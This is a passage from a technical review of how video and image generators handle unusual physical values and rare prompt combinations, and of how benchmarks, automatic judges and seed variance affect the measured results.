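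To find out which properties guide the matching, Kang and colleagues trained models on data in which two properties always went together. They trained one model only on videos of red balls and blue squares. When they gave it three opening frames of a blue ball, it generated a video in which the ball turned into a blue square. Given a red square, it generated one that turned into a red ball. The model kept the colour and changed the shape to match a training example. Objects kept their shape in every training video, but the model had not learned this as a general rule.

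Similar tests with other pairs of properties gave the order colour, size, velocity, shape, with the models most likely to preserve colour. Some steps in this order are clearer than others. After training on slow red balls and fast blue ones, the models made slow blue balls move much too fast but never changed their colour. They usually combined size and velocity correctly, favouring size only slightly and only at extreme values. The tests used plain shapes and a few chosen ranges of each property, and different ranges could change the order.

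When the researchers also gave the model the initial state as numbers, its errors outside the trained range rose slightly. Errors rose much more when they gave it the state as text. The first frames already showed everything the model needed, so the text added another input that could mislead it on unfamiliar values.

### Asking for a particular gravity

Unlike Kang and colleagues, who knew exactly what their models were trained on, Khanbayov and Kurban tested three pretrained generators whose training data they did not control (LTX-Video, CogVideoX-5B and DynamiCrafter). "Out of range" here means values that are rare or absent in natural video, such as the Moon's gravity. Each generator received a prompt describing the physics and a first frame showing a plain disk. The tests varied six parameters: gravity for a thrown ball, the frequency and damping of a pendulum, the bounciness of a ball,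 the stiffness of a spring, and friction on a slope.

Software then tracked the centre of the disk and fitted the curve that the law predicts. For a thrown ball, height is a quadratic function of time, and g is twice the size of the coefficient of t². The researchers discarded any clip in which the curve explained less than 80% of the variation in the motion. On 203 measurements from simulator videos, the recovered values rose by 1.0001 for each one-unit increase in the true value, so the method works.

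On the generators' videos, the corresponding slopes for gravity between 5 and 15 m/s² were −0.015, 0.070 and −0.025. A model that followed the request would have a slope of 1, and the confidence intervals for all three exclude that value. LTX-Video mostly left the disk hanging near its starting point, even when the prompt described violent acceleration under gravity like Jupiter's.

CogVideoX generated smooth falls at the wrong rate. With one seed, the disk fell at about 11.4 m/s² for every requested value, and with another it fell at about 7.1. The average of the two is 9.3, close to Earth's gravity, although neither seed produced a fall at that rate. Khanbayov and Kurban describe this pattern as

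θ̂ = c(z) + ε

where c(z) is a value that depends on the seed z, and ε is random error. The requested θ does not appear at all. To test the formula, they estimated how much of the variation in θ̂ comes from the seed:

seed share = Var(c) / [Var(c) + Var(ε)]

Eight of the 18 combinations of generator and parameter had enough usable clips for this analysis. The seed's share was above 0.9 in five of them and between 0.18 and 0.51 in the other three. For gravity in DynamiCrafter, it was 0.34.

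In the published procedure, the seed determines the scene's starting state as well as the random noise, so two seeds can produce different first frames. CogVideoX's rate of fall could therefore depend on the disk's initial position, not just on the noise. Varying the noise seed and the first frame independently would separate these causes. Whichever is responsible, the requested gravity made no detectable difference.

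Khanbayov and Kurban also reject both of the earlier explanations in all eight cases, but their test could not have detected a complete return to a global default. An explanation passes only if the requested values help to predict the generated ones. When α = 0, the generated values do not depend on the request, so no formula based on the request can pass. The case against a global default therefore rests on the differences between seeds, and for bounciness these are tiny. A ball with a bounciness of 1 leaves the ground as fast as it arrived. CogVideoX's usable clips all had a bounciness between 0.97 and 1.00, and DynamiCrafter's nearly all between 0.99 and 1.00, whatever the prompt requested. The seed accounts for nearly all of that variation, but for practical purposes both models have one default, a ball that loses almost no energy.

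A plain disk also gives no indication of scale, so the number of pixels per metre is ambiguous. This could explain why the recovered gravity was wrong, but not why it failed to rise with the requested gravity. It cannot explain the bounciness results either, because bounciness is a ratio without units.

The more serious limits concern coverage. Ten of the 18 combinations had no usable clips, in some cases because DynamiCrafter's 16-frame clips are too short to show one full oscillation. In the best combination, only 80% of clips were usable. The scenes look nothing like ordinary footage, and the versions of LTX-Video and CogVideoX tested were not the newest available. Only LTX-Video's response to gravity was statistically shown to be close to zero, and the data for the other slopes are too sparse to rule out a modest response.

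Khanbayov and Kurban also describe a 2026 study by Thozhiyoor and colleagues that measured gravity in photorealistic videos from current generators. Objects fell too slowly, with accelerations that tended towards a fixed value below Earth's. The researchers checked that this was not an error in scale or frame rate by comparing the falling times of two objects, because the ratio of falling times from rest depends only on the ratio of the heights. The study is better evidence for a global default in realistic scenes, but it did not vary the gravity users requested.

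### Newer models and outcomes that flip

*PhysResponse* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did vary it, testing ten newer image-to-video models on 20 kinds of everyday interaction, such as a sliding book that knocks over a can. The prompts stated gravity, friction and initial speed. To recover a parameter from a generated video, the researchers replayed the same scene in a simulator with different values until the motion matched. On correct simulator videos, this method had errors of 3.6% for gravity, 1.4% for friction and 1.1% for speed.

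| Model | Gravity error | Friction error | Speed error | Videos people judged measurable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-H3 | 73.5% | 68.7% | 76.8% | 96% |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 81.8% | 77.0% | 53.5% | 45% |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 86.5% | 77.0% | 63.9% | 58% |
| Wan2.2-I2V-A14B | 88.9% | 74.9% | 78.4% | 72% |
| CogVideoX-1.5 | 114.5% | 166.0% | 93.0% | 23% |

The percentages are harder to interpret than the rankings of the videos, because the scoring can count a video with no measurable motion as a 100% error. The rank correlation between requested and recovered gravity was between −0.13 and 0.16 across the ten models, compared with 0.77 for correct videos. When a prompt specified the Moon's gravity, MiniMax-H3 generated motion that matched 11.8 m/s², about seven times the Moon's actual gravity. Nearly all of this model's videos were measurable, so the result for newer models does not depend on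 a few trackable clips, whereas the result in PHYSWEEP did.

Li and colleagues also looked for pairs of conditions on either side of a threshold. In one scene, a fast book tips a can onto a shelf and a slower one leaves it on the table. A model that always leaves the can on the table scores 50% on single videos and 0% on pairs. PhysRVG, whose videos showed hardly any motion, had almost exactly these scores.

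MiniMax-H3 was right on 67.0% of outcomes near a threshold with one style of prompt and 69.6% with another, the best results in the test. But it got the outcomes on both sides of a threshold right in only 23.1% and 18.7% of pairs. If its successes had been independent, those figures would have been about 45% and 48%, so it evidently tended to generate the same outcome on both sides. Wan2.2-I2V-A14B did best on pairs, with 30.7% and 42.1%. All these scores are inflated because the prompts described the expected outcome. With prompts that left it out, no model got more than 12.0% of the pairs right.

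A correct outcome is weak evidence that the underlying motion is accurate, since a can, for example, may fall off a table under a wide range of gravities. Of 2,385 gravity measurements that also had a scored outcome, 929 had a large error in gravity but the right outcome, and only 48 had accurate gravity but the wrong outcome. Li and colleagues used a single seed, so their results cannot show whether the seed determines the physics in newer models too.

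### When one law hands over to another

Many everyday motions involve more than one law. Suppose a block slides without friction down a ramp 0.45 metres high and leaves a table horizontally, 0.8 metres above the floor. Its speed at the edge is √(2 × 9.8 × 0.45), or about 3 m/s, and it lands 1.2 metres away. If a generator instead starts the flight at 2 m/s, the block lands only 0.8 metres away. The slide and the flight would each look fine, but the block would suddenly lose speed between them.

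*Apple-π* (2026) includes such cases in a benchmark of 400 mechanics videos. Models receive a first frame with the physical quantities written next to the objects. They must read the quantities, identify the objects, choose a formula, show the scene at a given moment, and generate the full motion. The best of five video models, Seedance 2.0, averaged 0.473 out of 1 across these tasks and 0.315 on generating the motion. Veo 3.1 scored 0.313 and 0.160.

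Seedance 2.0 scored between 0.450 and 0.510 on the three groups of cases with a single law, and 0.389 on cases with several. *Apple-π* attributes this drop to a failure to carry position and speed from one law to the next. This is plausible, but the scores also depend on reading labels and choosing formulas, which may both be harder in a more complicated scene. Some models also did better on cases with several laws than on some cases with one. HunyuanVideo-1.5 scored lower on gravity alone, and VBVR-Wan2.2 scored lower on gravity alone and on momentum alone. Measuring an object's speed just before and just after one law gives way to the next would test the explanation directly.

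Appearance also mattered. Veo 3.1 averaged 0.356 on simulated scenes and 0.270 on real footage, although both involved the same physical laws. A model that had learned the laws independently of appearance should show a smaller drop, though the real footage may also have been harder to interpret and track.

Two image generators, GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2, scored about 0.70 overall but about 0.41 on the motion task, for which they produced only a few still frames. Most of their lead came from reading, choosing formulas and placing objects, so it is not good evidence that they simulate motion better.

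### Training with physical rewards

If ordinary training does not teach a law, further training might reward a model for obeying it. Le, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What about gravity in video generation?*, did this with Open-Sora, an open video model. They first fine-tuned it on 50,000 simulated videos of falling, thrown and sliding objects. Then they added a reward based on optical flow, an estimate of how far each pixel moves from one frame to the next. Under a constant force, the flow φ should change by the same amount at every step:

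φₜ₊₁ − 2φₜ + φₜ₋₁ = 0

An object that moves 2, 4 and then 6 pixels satisfies this, since 6 − 8 + 2 = 0, but one that moves 2, 4 and then 5 pixels does not.

The equation also holds when an object never moves or is missing from the video. When Le and colleagues used this reward alone, objects vanished from the videos. This version still had the lowest acceleration error of all, so that metric did not reveal the problem either. Adding a reward that compares the visual features of the generated video with those of a correct simulation kept the objects in view.

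The researchers tested the result on objects, backgrounds and physical conditions that were absent from training. The new conditions included higher throws, steeper ramps, faster slides and different friction.

| Error | Trained ranges, before reward | Trained ranges, after reward | Outside the ranges, before reward | Outside the ranges, after reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.110 | 0.096 | 0.130 | 0.121 |
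| Velocity | 0.279 | 0.263 | 0.423 | 0.382 |
| Acceleration | 3.32 | 3.04 | 6.15 | 5.16 |

The gains therefore held for unseen heights and speeds, where velocity and acceleration errors fell by a larger proportion than they did within the trained ranges. But every error outside the trained ranges was still higher after the reward than the corresponding error inside them had been before it. Part of this difference is expected, because faster objects produce larger absolute errors for the same relative error.

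These results do not extend to unusual gravity. Every simulation used 9.81 m/s², and any constant acceleration satisfies the flow equation, even half the correct value. The reward trains a model to keep acceleration constant, but the model has to learn the correct value from the simulated videos.

*PISA Experiments* (2025) had earlier post-trained video models on simulated falling objects and concluded that such training is likely to be essential to future world models, but warned of its limits. Its rewards compare a generated video with the correct simulation. When Le and colleagues applied three of these rewards to their own model, the optical-flow version improved the five error measures by 7.6% on average, compared with 9.8% for their method. The depth and object-outline versions improved them by less than 1%. The optical-flow version lowered acceleration error more than their method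 did, but made some kinds of motion worse.

Li and colleagues came closer to teaching models to follow physical values given in the prompt. They fine-tuned Wan2.2-TI2V-5B on videos of 16 of their 20 interaction types, with gravity ranging from 1.62 to 24 m/s², and added an encoder for the numbers in the prompt. On the four types left out of training, gravity error fell from 140.3% to between 39.8% and 68.6%, depending on the style of the training prompts. Speed error fell from 93.1% to between 13.0% and 16.4%. The fine-tuned models also had lower errors for gravity and ramp friction on real videos.

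This is the best evidence here that training can make a video model respond to physical values in a new kind of scene. The test used new scenes with familiar objects and ranges of values, so it is closer to compositional generalization than to extrapolation. The encoder's contribution is uncertain because the models with the encoder trained for longer than those without it. Better parameters did not reliably improve outcomes. With one style of prompt, the share of correct pairs rose from 0% to about 15%, but with the other it rose from 8.3% to 10.2% in one model and fell to 4.8% in the other.

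Other attempts to train for physical realism have had mixed effects on these measures. PhysRVG had a lower friction error than the model it was built from, but higher errors for gravity and speed. VideoGPA, built from the same model, reduced the gravity and friction errors but slightly increased the speed error.

### Tasks that nobody trained for

In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim that video models generalize. They report that Veo 3 can do many things it was not explicitly trained to do, such as outlining objects, detecting edges, solving mazes, simulating tool use and recognising physical properties. They argue that video models are developing from single-task tools into general ones, as language models did. All of them work at Google DeepMind, which makes Veo. *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?*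 (2025) describes later work that applied the approach to medical images and found that video models could outline anatomical structures in CT scans and forecast later stages of a scan.

These findings are hard to reconcile with the view that video models only replay training clips, because a model that returned the nearest training video would be unlikely to solve an unfamiliar maze. The findings also suggest that Kang and colleagues' small models, trained on a few moving shapes, are a poor guide to the full range of what a large model can learn from web video.

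But a new task is different from a new value of a physical quantity such as gravity. "Not explicitly trained" means that the task was not a training goal, and web video may still contain many examples of outlined objects and people using tools. A model can succeed on such tasks by recombining familiar material, which even Kang and colleagues' models learned to do as training coverage grew. To show unusual gravity, a model must produce a rate of motion that ordinary footage rarely contains and connect it with a number or phrase in the prompt. A model may well have learned that objects fall slowly on the Moon and still generate a fall at the usual speed, much as BAGEL could state facts about characters that it failed to draw.

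Veo 3.1's low score on motion in *Apple-π* supports this distinction, though the score comes from a different version of the model and different tasks. Neither PHYSWEEP nor PhysResponse included Veo or Seedance. Running their tests on these models, with several seeds for each requested value, would show whether the abilities that Wiedemer and colleagues found extend to following a physical law at values that are rare in training videos.

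## How the failures are measured

To show that a generator fails out of distribution, researchers have to establish both that the request lay outside the training data and that the output did not match the request. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a model can fail on a familiar request or succeed on one that only looks unfamiliar.

### Is anything new to a model trained on the web?

A common objection is that nothing can be out of distribution for a model trained on the web. The argument has four steps:

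1. Web collections hold billions of images, on nearly every subject and in nearly every style.
2. Almost any request therefore has close matches in the training data.
3. A request with close matches is not out of distribution.
4. A correct output therefore shows no ability to generalize, and a wrong one must have some other cause than unfamiliar data.

Some standard tests contain images that have close matches on the web. ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings, is an out-of-distribution test for models trained on ImageNet's photographs. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) found that 0.04% of the drawings have near-duplicates in ImageNet's training images, while 3.1% have them in LAION-400M, a web collection of about 400 million captioned images.

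Combinations are a different matter, because there are far too many of them. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, build test prompts from 40 objects, 18 attributes, six counts and nine relations. A phrase such as "four white bicycles" has 6 × 18 × 40 = 4,320 versions. Joining three such phrases, with different objects and one of six spatial relations between neighbours, gives

4,320 × 6 × 4,212 × 6 × 4,104 ≈ 2.7 trillion prompts

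This count includes each scene twice, because a bicycle to the left of a cow is also a cow to the right of a bicycle. So there are about 1.3 trillion distinct scenes. Five billion images, each showing a different scene, would cover less than 0.4% of them.

The dispute is about unusual requests, such as three metal croissants behind seven purple flamingos, and for those the count is a strong reason to reject step 2. Close matches may well exist for the requests people usually make.

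Close matches don't explain every success either. CLIP correctly classified 35% of the sketches that had no similar image in the web collection and up to 69% of those with near-duplicates. To test whether the matches caused this difference, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed them and retrained CLIP. They measured the similarity s between two images as the cosine between CLIP's own vectors for them, and deleted a web image x if, for any test image t,

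s(t, x) > the largest s(t, y) for any y in ImageNet's training images

After that, the web collection contained no images closer to the test images than ImageNet's were. CLIP's accuracy fell on some test sets but stayed high overall, so most of its success must have come from properties of the data other than similarity to the test images.

CLIP does not generate images, and a generator might depend more on close matches. The rule also removes a drawing only if it is closer to a test sketch than every ImageNet image is, so CLIP could still have learned from the remaining drawings. Removing every drawing from the collection would be a harder test.

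### Evidence when the training data are secret

Developers of commercial generators rarely publish their training data, so outside testers rely on indirect evidence.

Researchers who can't access a model's training data can count how often a concept appears in the captions of a public dataset and assume that the undisclosed data is similar. Udandarao and colleagues found that concept frequencies correlate across public datasets. But counts of "horse" and "astronaut" don't measure how many pictures show a horse on top of an astronaut, and captions may leave out things that the pictures show.

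How often an attribute appears in the training images is a good guide to a model's defaults. In *DIMCIM*, Teotia, Ross and colleagues (2025) trained a generator on CC12M, a public image collection. They compared how often objects had each attribute in the training images and in images generated from prompts that named only the object. The correlation was 0.85. Bowls, for instance, were mostly ceramic in both. Exceptions included flying birds, which were fairly common in the training images but which the model hardly ever drew unless the prompt mentioned flying.

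Researchers can be certain that a model has not seen a combination if they leave it out of the training data, but this requires training the model themselves. In practice, they have mostly done so with small models and artificial scenes.

Researchers who cannot inspect a model's training data can test it on something more recent, such as a building that opened after the model's release. The building cannot be in the original training data, but the developer may have updated the model since, and some products search the web before generating an image. Unless the prompt describes the building, a wrong picture shows only that the model lacked information about its appearance.

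Some researchers infer from a model's low score that the images were unfamiliar to it. For example, if a model does no better than guessing on tissue slides, they conclude that it probably saw few of them in training. This reasoning becomes circular when they then use the same score as evidence that unfamiliar images cause errors. Scores near or below chance can also result from answers in the wrong format, which probably explains kosmos-2's 0% on questions with two possible answers.

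### Making ordinary items unusual

*MMDT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a suite of safety and reliability tests, uses altered versions of ordinary prompts and photographs. For image generators, a language model rewrote prompts in Shakespearean English or with rare words and sentence structures, keeping the meaning. The 800 rewritten prompts are divided equally between general helpfulness, counting, spatial relations and attributes. For multimodal language models, the researchers wrote 960 questions about photographs they had blurred, pixelated, added noise to or restyled as paintings.

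DALL·E 3 and DeepFloyd IF lost about 17% of their performance overall, and every other generator lost more than 25% under at least one of the two styles. The losses were largest for spatial relations and attributes. Among the language models, GPT-4o had the best scores but still lost about 16%. Performance fell most on counting, by about 30%. Painting styles usually reduced performance less than blur and noise did.

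These drops are hard to generalize from because Xu and colleagues kept only items that certain trial models got right in the ordinary version and wrong in the altered one, which can happen by luck alone. Suppose a trial model draws 80% of prompts correctly in either style, with each attempt independent. It will pass the plain version and fail the Shakespearean one on 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of prompts. On a benchmark made of those prompts, its recorded score falls from 100% to 0%, although the style made no difference. The selection doesn't build this luck into other models' scores, but those models may have the same real weaknesses as the trial models. The published drops therefore apply to prompts chosen for their difficulty, and drops on ordinary Shakespearean prompts may be smaller.

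It is also unclear how unfamiliar the altered items are. The web has plenty of Shakespeare and imitation Van Gogh, but probably few captions in Elizabethan English. The Shakespearean prompts therefore resemble the Faroese request for a picture of a dog, in which the picture is familiar and only the condition is new. Heavy blur also destroys information. If people cannot count the birds in a blurred photograph either, the model's error is not a failure to generalize. Testing people on the same items would show whether this is the case.

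### What automatic scores measure

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) uses an image-recognition network to turn every generated and real image into a list of features. It depends on the mean μ and covariance Σ of the features in each batch:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

With a single feature, this reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Suppose that feature measured how full a wine glass is, and that the glasses in the real photographs were 0.33 full on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A generator whose glasses had the same mean and standard deviation would get a distance of 0, the best possible score. One that correctly filled every glass to the brim would get a worse score of 0.67² + 0.1² ≈ 0.46. Using photographs of brim-full glasses as the reference set would solve the problem, but few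 such photographs exist.

CLIP similarity is the cosine between CLIP's vector for the image and its vector for the prompt. It needs no reference photographs and is reasonably good at checking whether the main subject is present. It is much less reliable on counts and on who is doing what to whom, and CLIP is less accurate on rare concepts.

Object detectors check specific properties of generated images. In *GenEval* (2023), a detector finds and counts the objects, CLIP classifies the colour inside each outline, and the box coordinates give the relative positions. The detector was trained on COCO, a set of everyday photographs, so it may miss objects that look different from those in COCO. Kamath and colleagues show a dining table generated by BAGEL that the detector missed. Tables in COCO are usually seen from above, surrounded by chairs or people. The position rule also tends to reject a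 suitcase under a table, because the two boxes overlap too much.

Model judges can handle a wider range of requests. VQAScore, a common method, is the probability that a multimodal language model answers "yes" when asked whether the image shows what the prompt describes. The judge has its own training data and defaults, so an image requested to test the generator may also be unusual for the judge.

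*FineGRAIN* (Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) includes an example of how these scores can mislead. Five generators received a prompt for a person hitting a hard drum with sand on it. The impact should make the sand fly up. Only Stable Diffusion 3.5 got this right, yet its image had the lowest CLIP similarity of the five and the third-highest VQAScore. The researchers chose this example to show their own judge succeeding where the other scores failed, so it is weak evidence of how often that happens.

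### How a judge's errors change the score

Suppose a judge accepts a share a of correct images and a share b of wrong ones. If the true success rate is t, the measured rate is

m = a t + b (1 − t)

If a generator draws a rare concept correctly 5% of the time, and a judge accepts 95% of correct images and 20% of incorrect ones, the measured score is 0.95 × 5% + 0.20 × 95% = 23.75%, nearly five times the true rate. Only one in five accepted images is correct. Doubling the true rate to 10% raises the measured score only to 27.5%.

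Rearranging the formula gives the true rate, t = (m − b) / (a − b), but a small error in b makes this estimate unreliable. With b = 22% instead of 20%, the estimate for the first generator drops from 5% to 2.4%. A tester would need to measure b on the unusual images, because a judge that expects the default may accept it more often there than on ordinary images.

When most images are correct, the detector's errors lower the score instead, because there are many correct images to reject and few wrong ones to accept. GenEval's scores show this. Kamath and colleagues collected 23,226 human ratings of images from eight generators and found that the benchmark had drifted from human judgment as generators improved. The table gives the results without prompt rewriting. The last column shows the calculated score GenEval would have reported if its detector had always accepted 80% of correct images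 and 19% of wrong ones.

| Generator | GenEval score | Human score | GenEval score with fixed error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% | 44.9% |
| SDXL | 53.5% | 56.6% | 53.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8% | 75.2% | 64.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6% | 77.0% | 66.0% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9% | 73.1% | 63.6% |
| BAGEL | 78.8% | 87.7% | 72.5% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% | 75.4% |
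| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% | 75.8% |

Kamath and colleagues attribute the drift to newer images looking less like the detector's training data. The dining table example supports this, but the last column shows that a detector with constant error rates could produce an equally large gap. The two error rates are guesses that fit the oldest models, not measurements. Comparing how many correct images the detector rejects for each generator would distinguish the two explanations.

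The drift changes how the models rank. Gemini came third on GenEval but practically tied with Qwen-Image for first place in human ratings. With rewritten prompts, people accepted at least 94.8% of the images from each of the four strongest generators, so GenEval's prompts are now barely useful for distinguishing good models.

*EPIC* (2026) reports a similar problem with a newer system. GenEval's detector rejected 227 of the system's images, but GPT-5.5 judged 190 of those correct. This is weaker evidence than human ratings because GPT-5.5 may be too lenient. The audit also did not include the images the detector accepted.

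*SANEval* (2026) found a correlation of −0.03 between GenEval's scores and human ratings. The correlation for SANEval's own method was 0.22, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the ratings.

### Harder prompts and smaller questions

GenEval 2 replaces GenEval's prompts with 800 new ones that combine objects, attributes and relations largely at random. Each prompt contains three to ten atoms, where an atom is a single object, attribute, count or relation. The best generator in the human study got 35.8% of the prompts entirely right.

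A model can score low on long prompts without being bad at combining things, because each additional atom is another chance for error. If a model drew each atom correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would get 73% of three-atom prompts right and 35% of ten-atom prompts. Only a score below the product of the per-atom accuracies would point to a problem with combining them.

Kamath and colleagues also propose a judge called Soft-TIFA, which uses a separate question for each atom and combines the answers. It gives a correct image a higher score than a wrong one 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore with the same underlying model. They argue that questions about single atoms should also stay reliable for longer as generators change, but this can only be tested on later generators.

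Hayes and colleagues wrote 25 to 30 prompts for each of 27 failure modes, ran them on five generators, and had a person grade every image. The table shows some of the success rates.

| Failure mode | FLUX.1-dev | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours on the right objects | 93.3% | 96.7% | 40.0% |
| Spatial relations | 50.0% | 23.3% | 10.0% |
| Leaving something out | 25.0% | 46.4% | 46.4% |
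| Reversed roles, such as a unicorn riding a man | 6.7% | 6.7% | 0% |
| Exact counts | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 27 | 51.0% | 40.1% | 21.1% |

The choice of prompts matters as much as the choice of judge. People accepted 73.1% of FLUX.1-dev's images on GenEval but 51.0% on this set of prompts. Requests to reverse a familiar scene were among the hardest, which is further evidence that these models still had strong defaults.

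For most failure modes, the FineGRAIN judge uses questions about specific contents of the image instead of a question about whether it matches the prompt. For "three dogs", a language model writes the question "How many dogs are in this image?", a multimodal language model answers it, and the first model compares the answer with the prompt. Hayes and colleagues found that on some failure modes, judges shown the prompt were more likely to confirm that the image matched it. The FineGRAIN judge's verdicts matched people's 67.4% of the time, compared with 57.7% for VQAScore.

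That improvement is less impressive than it looks. People rejected about 67% of all the images, so a judge that rejected every image would have agreed with them that often. Part of the analysis used only prompts on which some generators succeeded and others failed, so this comparison may not be exact. Hayes and colleagues also report near-human performance on exact counts and long passages of text, but every image in those two categories was wrong, so the agreement there shows only that the judge can reject bad images.

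### What a model does and what it can do

A generator that draws only wooden tables may be unable to draw glass ones, or it may simply prefer wood when the prompt leaves the choice open. DIMCIM measures the two separately. For an attribute a, such as "glass", a version of VQAScore rates every image, and the attribute's score is

S(a) = average rating for a − average rating for the other attributes of the same type

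The Does-It metric uses plain prompts such as "a table in a living room". It equals 1 minus the average absolute value of S, so a high value means no attribute dominates. The Can-It metric is the average S(a) over prompts that ask for attribute a. The benchmark has 30 kinds of object, 494 attributes, 930 plain prompts and 14,641 specific ones. Teotia and colleagues generated 30 images for each specific prompt.

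| Model | Does-It | Can-It |
|---|---|---|
| LDM2.1, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.815 | 0.299 |
| LDM3.5L, 8.1 billion parameters | 0.799 | 0.374 |
| FLUX.1-dev, 12 billion parameters | 0.785 | 0.326 |
| Flow-Int, guidance 2 | 0.839 | 0.261 |
| Flow-Int, guidance 5 | 0.809 | 0.309 |
| Flow-Int, guidance 7.5 | 0.802 | 0.315 |

Teotia and colleagues conclude that larger models follow specific requests better but produce less varied output. The evidence for an effect of size is weak, because the four models, including the 1.9-billion-parameter Flow-Int, were trained differently, and the largest does not have the best Can-It score. Stronger guidance also made Flow-Int follow requests more closely and made its default output less varied. This result is more convincing, because only one setting changed within a single model.

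The most informative cases are attributes that a model draws by default but not on request. LDM3.5L often drew birds with closed wings when the prompt did not mention wings, but struggled when it asked for closed ones. Flow-Int did the same with full refrigerators. The models can draw these pictures, so a lack of suitable training data cannot explain the failures. They seem not to have learned which pictures the words describe. A test that used only specific requests would have missed the difference between default and requested attributes.

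The Can-It metric mostly covers familiar requests, although Teotia and colleagues call it a measure of generalization. A language model suggested attributes that were plausible for everyday scenes and skipped any that made a prompt sound unnatural. Can-It scores are also hard to interpret on their own. If the judge gave 0.8 to the right attribute and 0.3 to the wrong ones even in perfect pictures, a perfect generator would score only 0.5.

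### The same items in both directions

*AMVICC* (Basappa, Goel et al., 2026) tested whether models that interpret images and models that generate them fail on the same visual features. It started from MMVP, a set of 300 questions about pairs of images that CLIP encodes as similar but people can easily tell apart. Eleven multimodal language models answered the questions. Three image generators received prompts asking for the feature in each correct answer, such as a dog looking to the right. A model got credit for a pair only if it was right on both images.

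| Category | Language models, pairs correct | Image generators, pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and appearance | 75.3% | 81.0% |
| Counts | 56.1% | 47.2% |
| Position | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| Viewpoint | 58.0% | 77.8% |
| Text | 67.0% | 38.1% |
| Average of nine categories | 64.2% | 59.2% |

Counts and positions were hard both to draw and to recognize, while text was much harder to draw than to read. The averages cover generators with very different results, from 35.0% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large to 83.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. The percentages imply only seven pairs on text and nine on viewpoint.

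The generators and the language models were weak in the same categories, but that doesn't establish a shared cause. They were separate systems, and GPT-4 graded the written answers while people graded the pictures. Testing both directions item by item within one unified model would be better evidence.

MMVP scores are also hard to interpret because the models' training data is unknown. The best language model, Llama 3.2 with 90 billion parameters, got 84.2% of pairs right, ahead of GPT-4o at 71.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 70.4%. Llama's unusual design might explain its lead, but MMVP has been public since 2024, so some models may have trained on its questions.

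### Why seeds and concepts need separate results

Basappa and colleagues ran 20 of their specific prompts three times on DALL·E 3, which got 18, 17 and 18 right. They concluded that randomness hardly matters. The total was stable, but some prompts succeeded in only two of the three runs. Testing a single image per prompt can therefore give a fair average over many prompts and still give the wrong result for any one of them.

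Average scores are noisier than many comparisons assume. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) estimates that scoring one image per prompt gives a standard error of about 1.3 points for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 2.4 for FLUX.2 klein. With four seeds per prompt, these fall to about 0.6 and 1.2. If two models each have a standard error of 2.4 points, the standard error of the difference between them is √2 × 2.4 ≈ 3.4 points. Kamath and colleagues note that image-generation papers often report gains of 2 to 3 points, which could easily be noise when the standard error is that large.

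An average score doesn't show what went wrong, however many seeds it includes. A score of 50% could mean that every prompt works half the time, in which case a user can try again, or that half the prompts never work. In Khanbayov and Kurban's gravity tests, averaging two seeds gave a value close to Earth's gravity that neither seed had produced.

An average score can hide the concepts a model always gets wrong. A model that always draws 90 of 100 concepts correctly and always fails on the other ten has the same average as one that draws every concept correctly 90% of the time. Finding those ten requires generating several images per concept, and even with ten images each, the standard error is 16 percentage points when the true success rate is 50%. *EvalGIM* (2024), a library of evaluation tools, reports results separately by group and checks whether the ranking of models is robust.

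### A sound test of one request

A better test could build on the wine glass filled to the brim, using four prompts fixed in advance: a wine glass, a wine glass one third full, a wine glass filled to the brim, and a tumbler filled to the brim. If a model fills the tumbler but not the wine glass, it has connected the phrase with the right picture, and its default picture of a wine glass is the likely obstacle. If it fills neither, the phrase itself may be the problem. If the model's training data were public, the tester could count brim-full glasses in the images as well as in the captions.

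Each prompt would need at least 20 seeds, with the results reported separately. The judge would have to estimate how full the glass is without seeing the prompt. For every generator, people would then check a random sample of the images the judge accepted and rejected to measure both error rates.

The judge should also rate real photographs of full glasses. *TIFA* (2023) used real images this way and found that generators' scores fell on prompts with more than five objects, people or foods, while those of real photographs stayed level. The drop therefore came from the generators rather than from the judge's errors on crowded pictures.

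Another useful baseline is a judge that receives no image. *SugarCrepe* (2023) examined tests that ask a model to pick the right caption for an image from two similar ones. Programs that were given only the captions, and picked the more plausible or grammatical one, outscored 17 CLIP models on nine of ten existing tasks. A judge of wine glasses could make the opposite mistake and answer "a third full" for every picture. Shuffling the requests among the finished images, as Sethi and colleagues did, would show how high a generator can score when its pictures are unrelated to the prompts.

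## Remedies in the data and the training

Developers can try to prevent these failures by changing the training data, or by training a model further once it can generate images. To change the data, they can improve the captions, add images or give rare concepts more weight. In further training, they can use examples of correct outputs or reward the model's own outputs when they match the request.

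### New captions for old images

A generator cannot connect a word with a picture if the captions leave the word out. Recaptioning addresses this by having a multimodal language model write a detailed caption for each training image. OpenAI popularized the technique in 2023 with DALL-E 3, described in *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*. Open models now use it too. In *OmniGen2*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a unified model on about 140 million public image-caption pairs, some from a recaptioned web collection, and 10 million images of their own, captioned by the language model Qwen2.5-VL.

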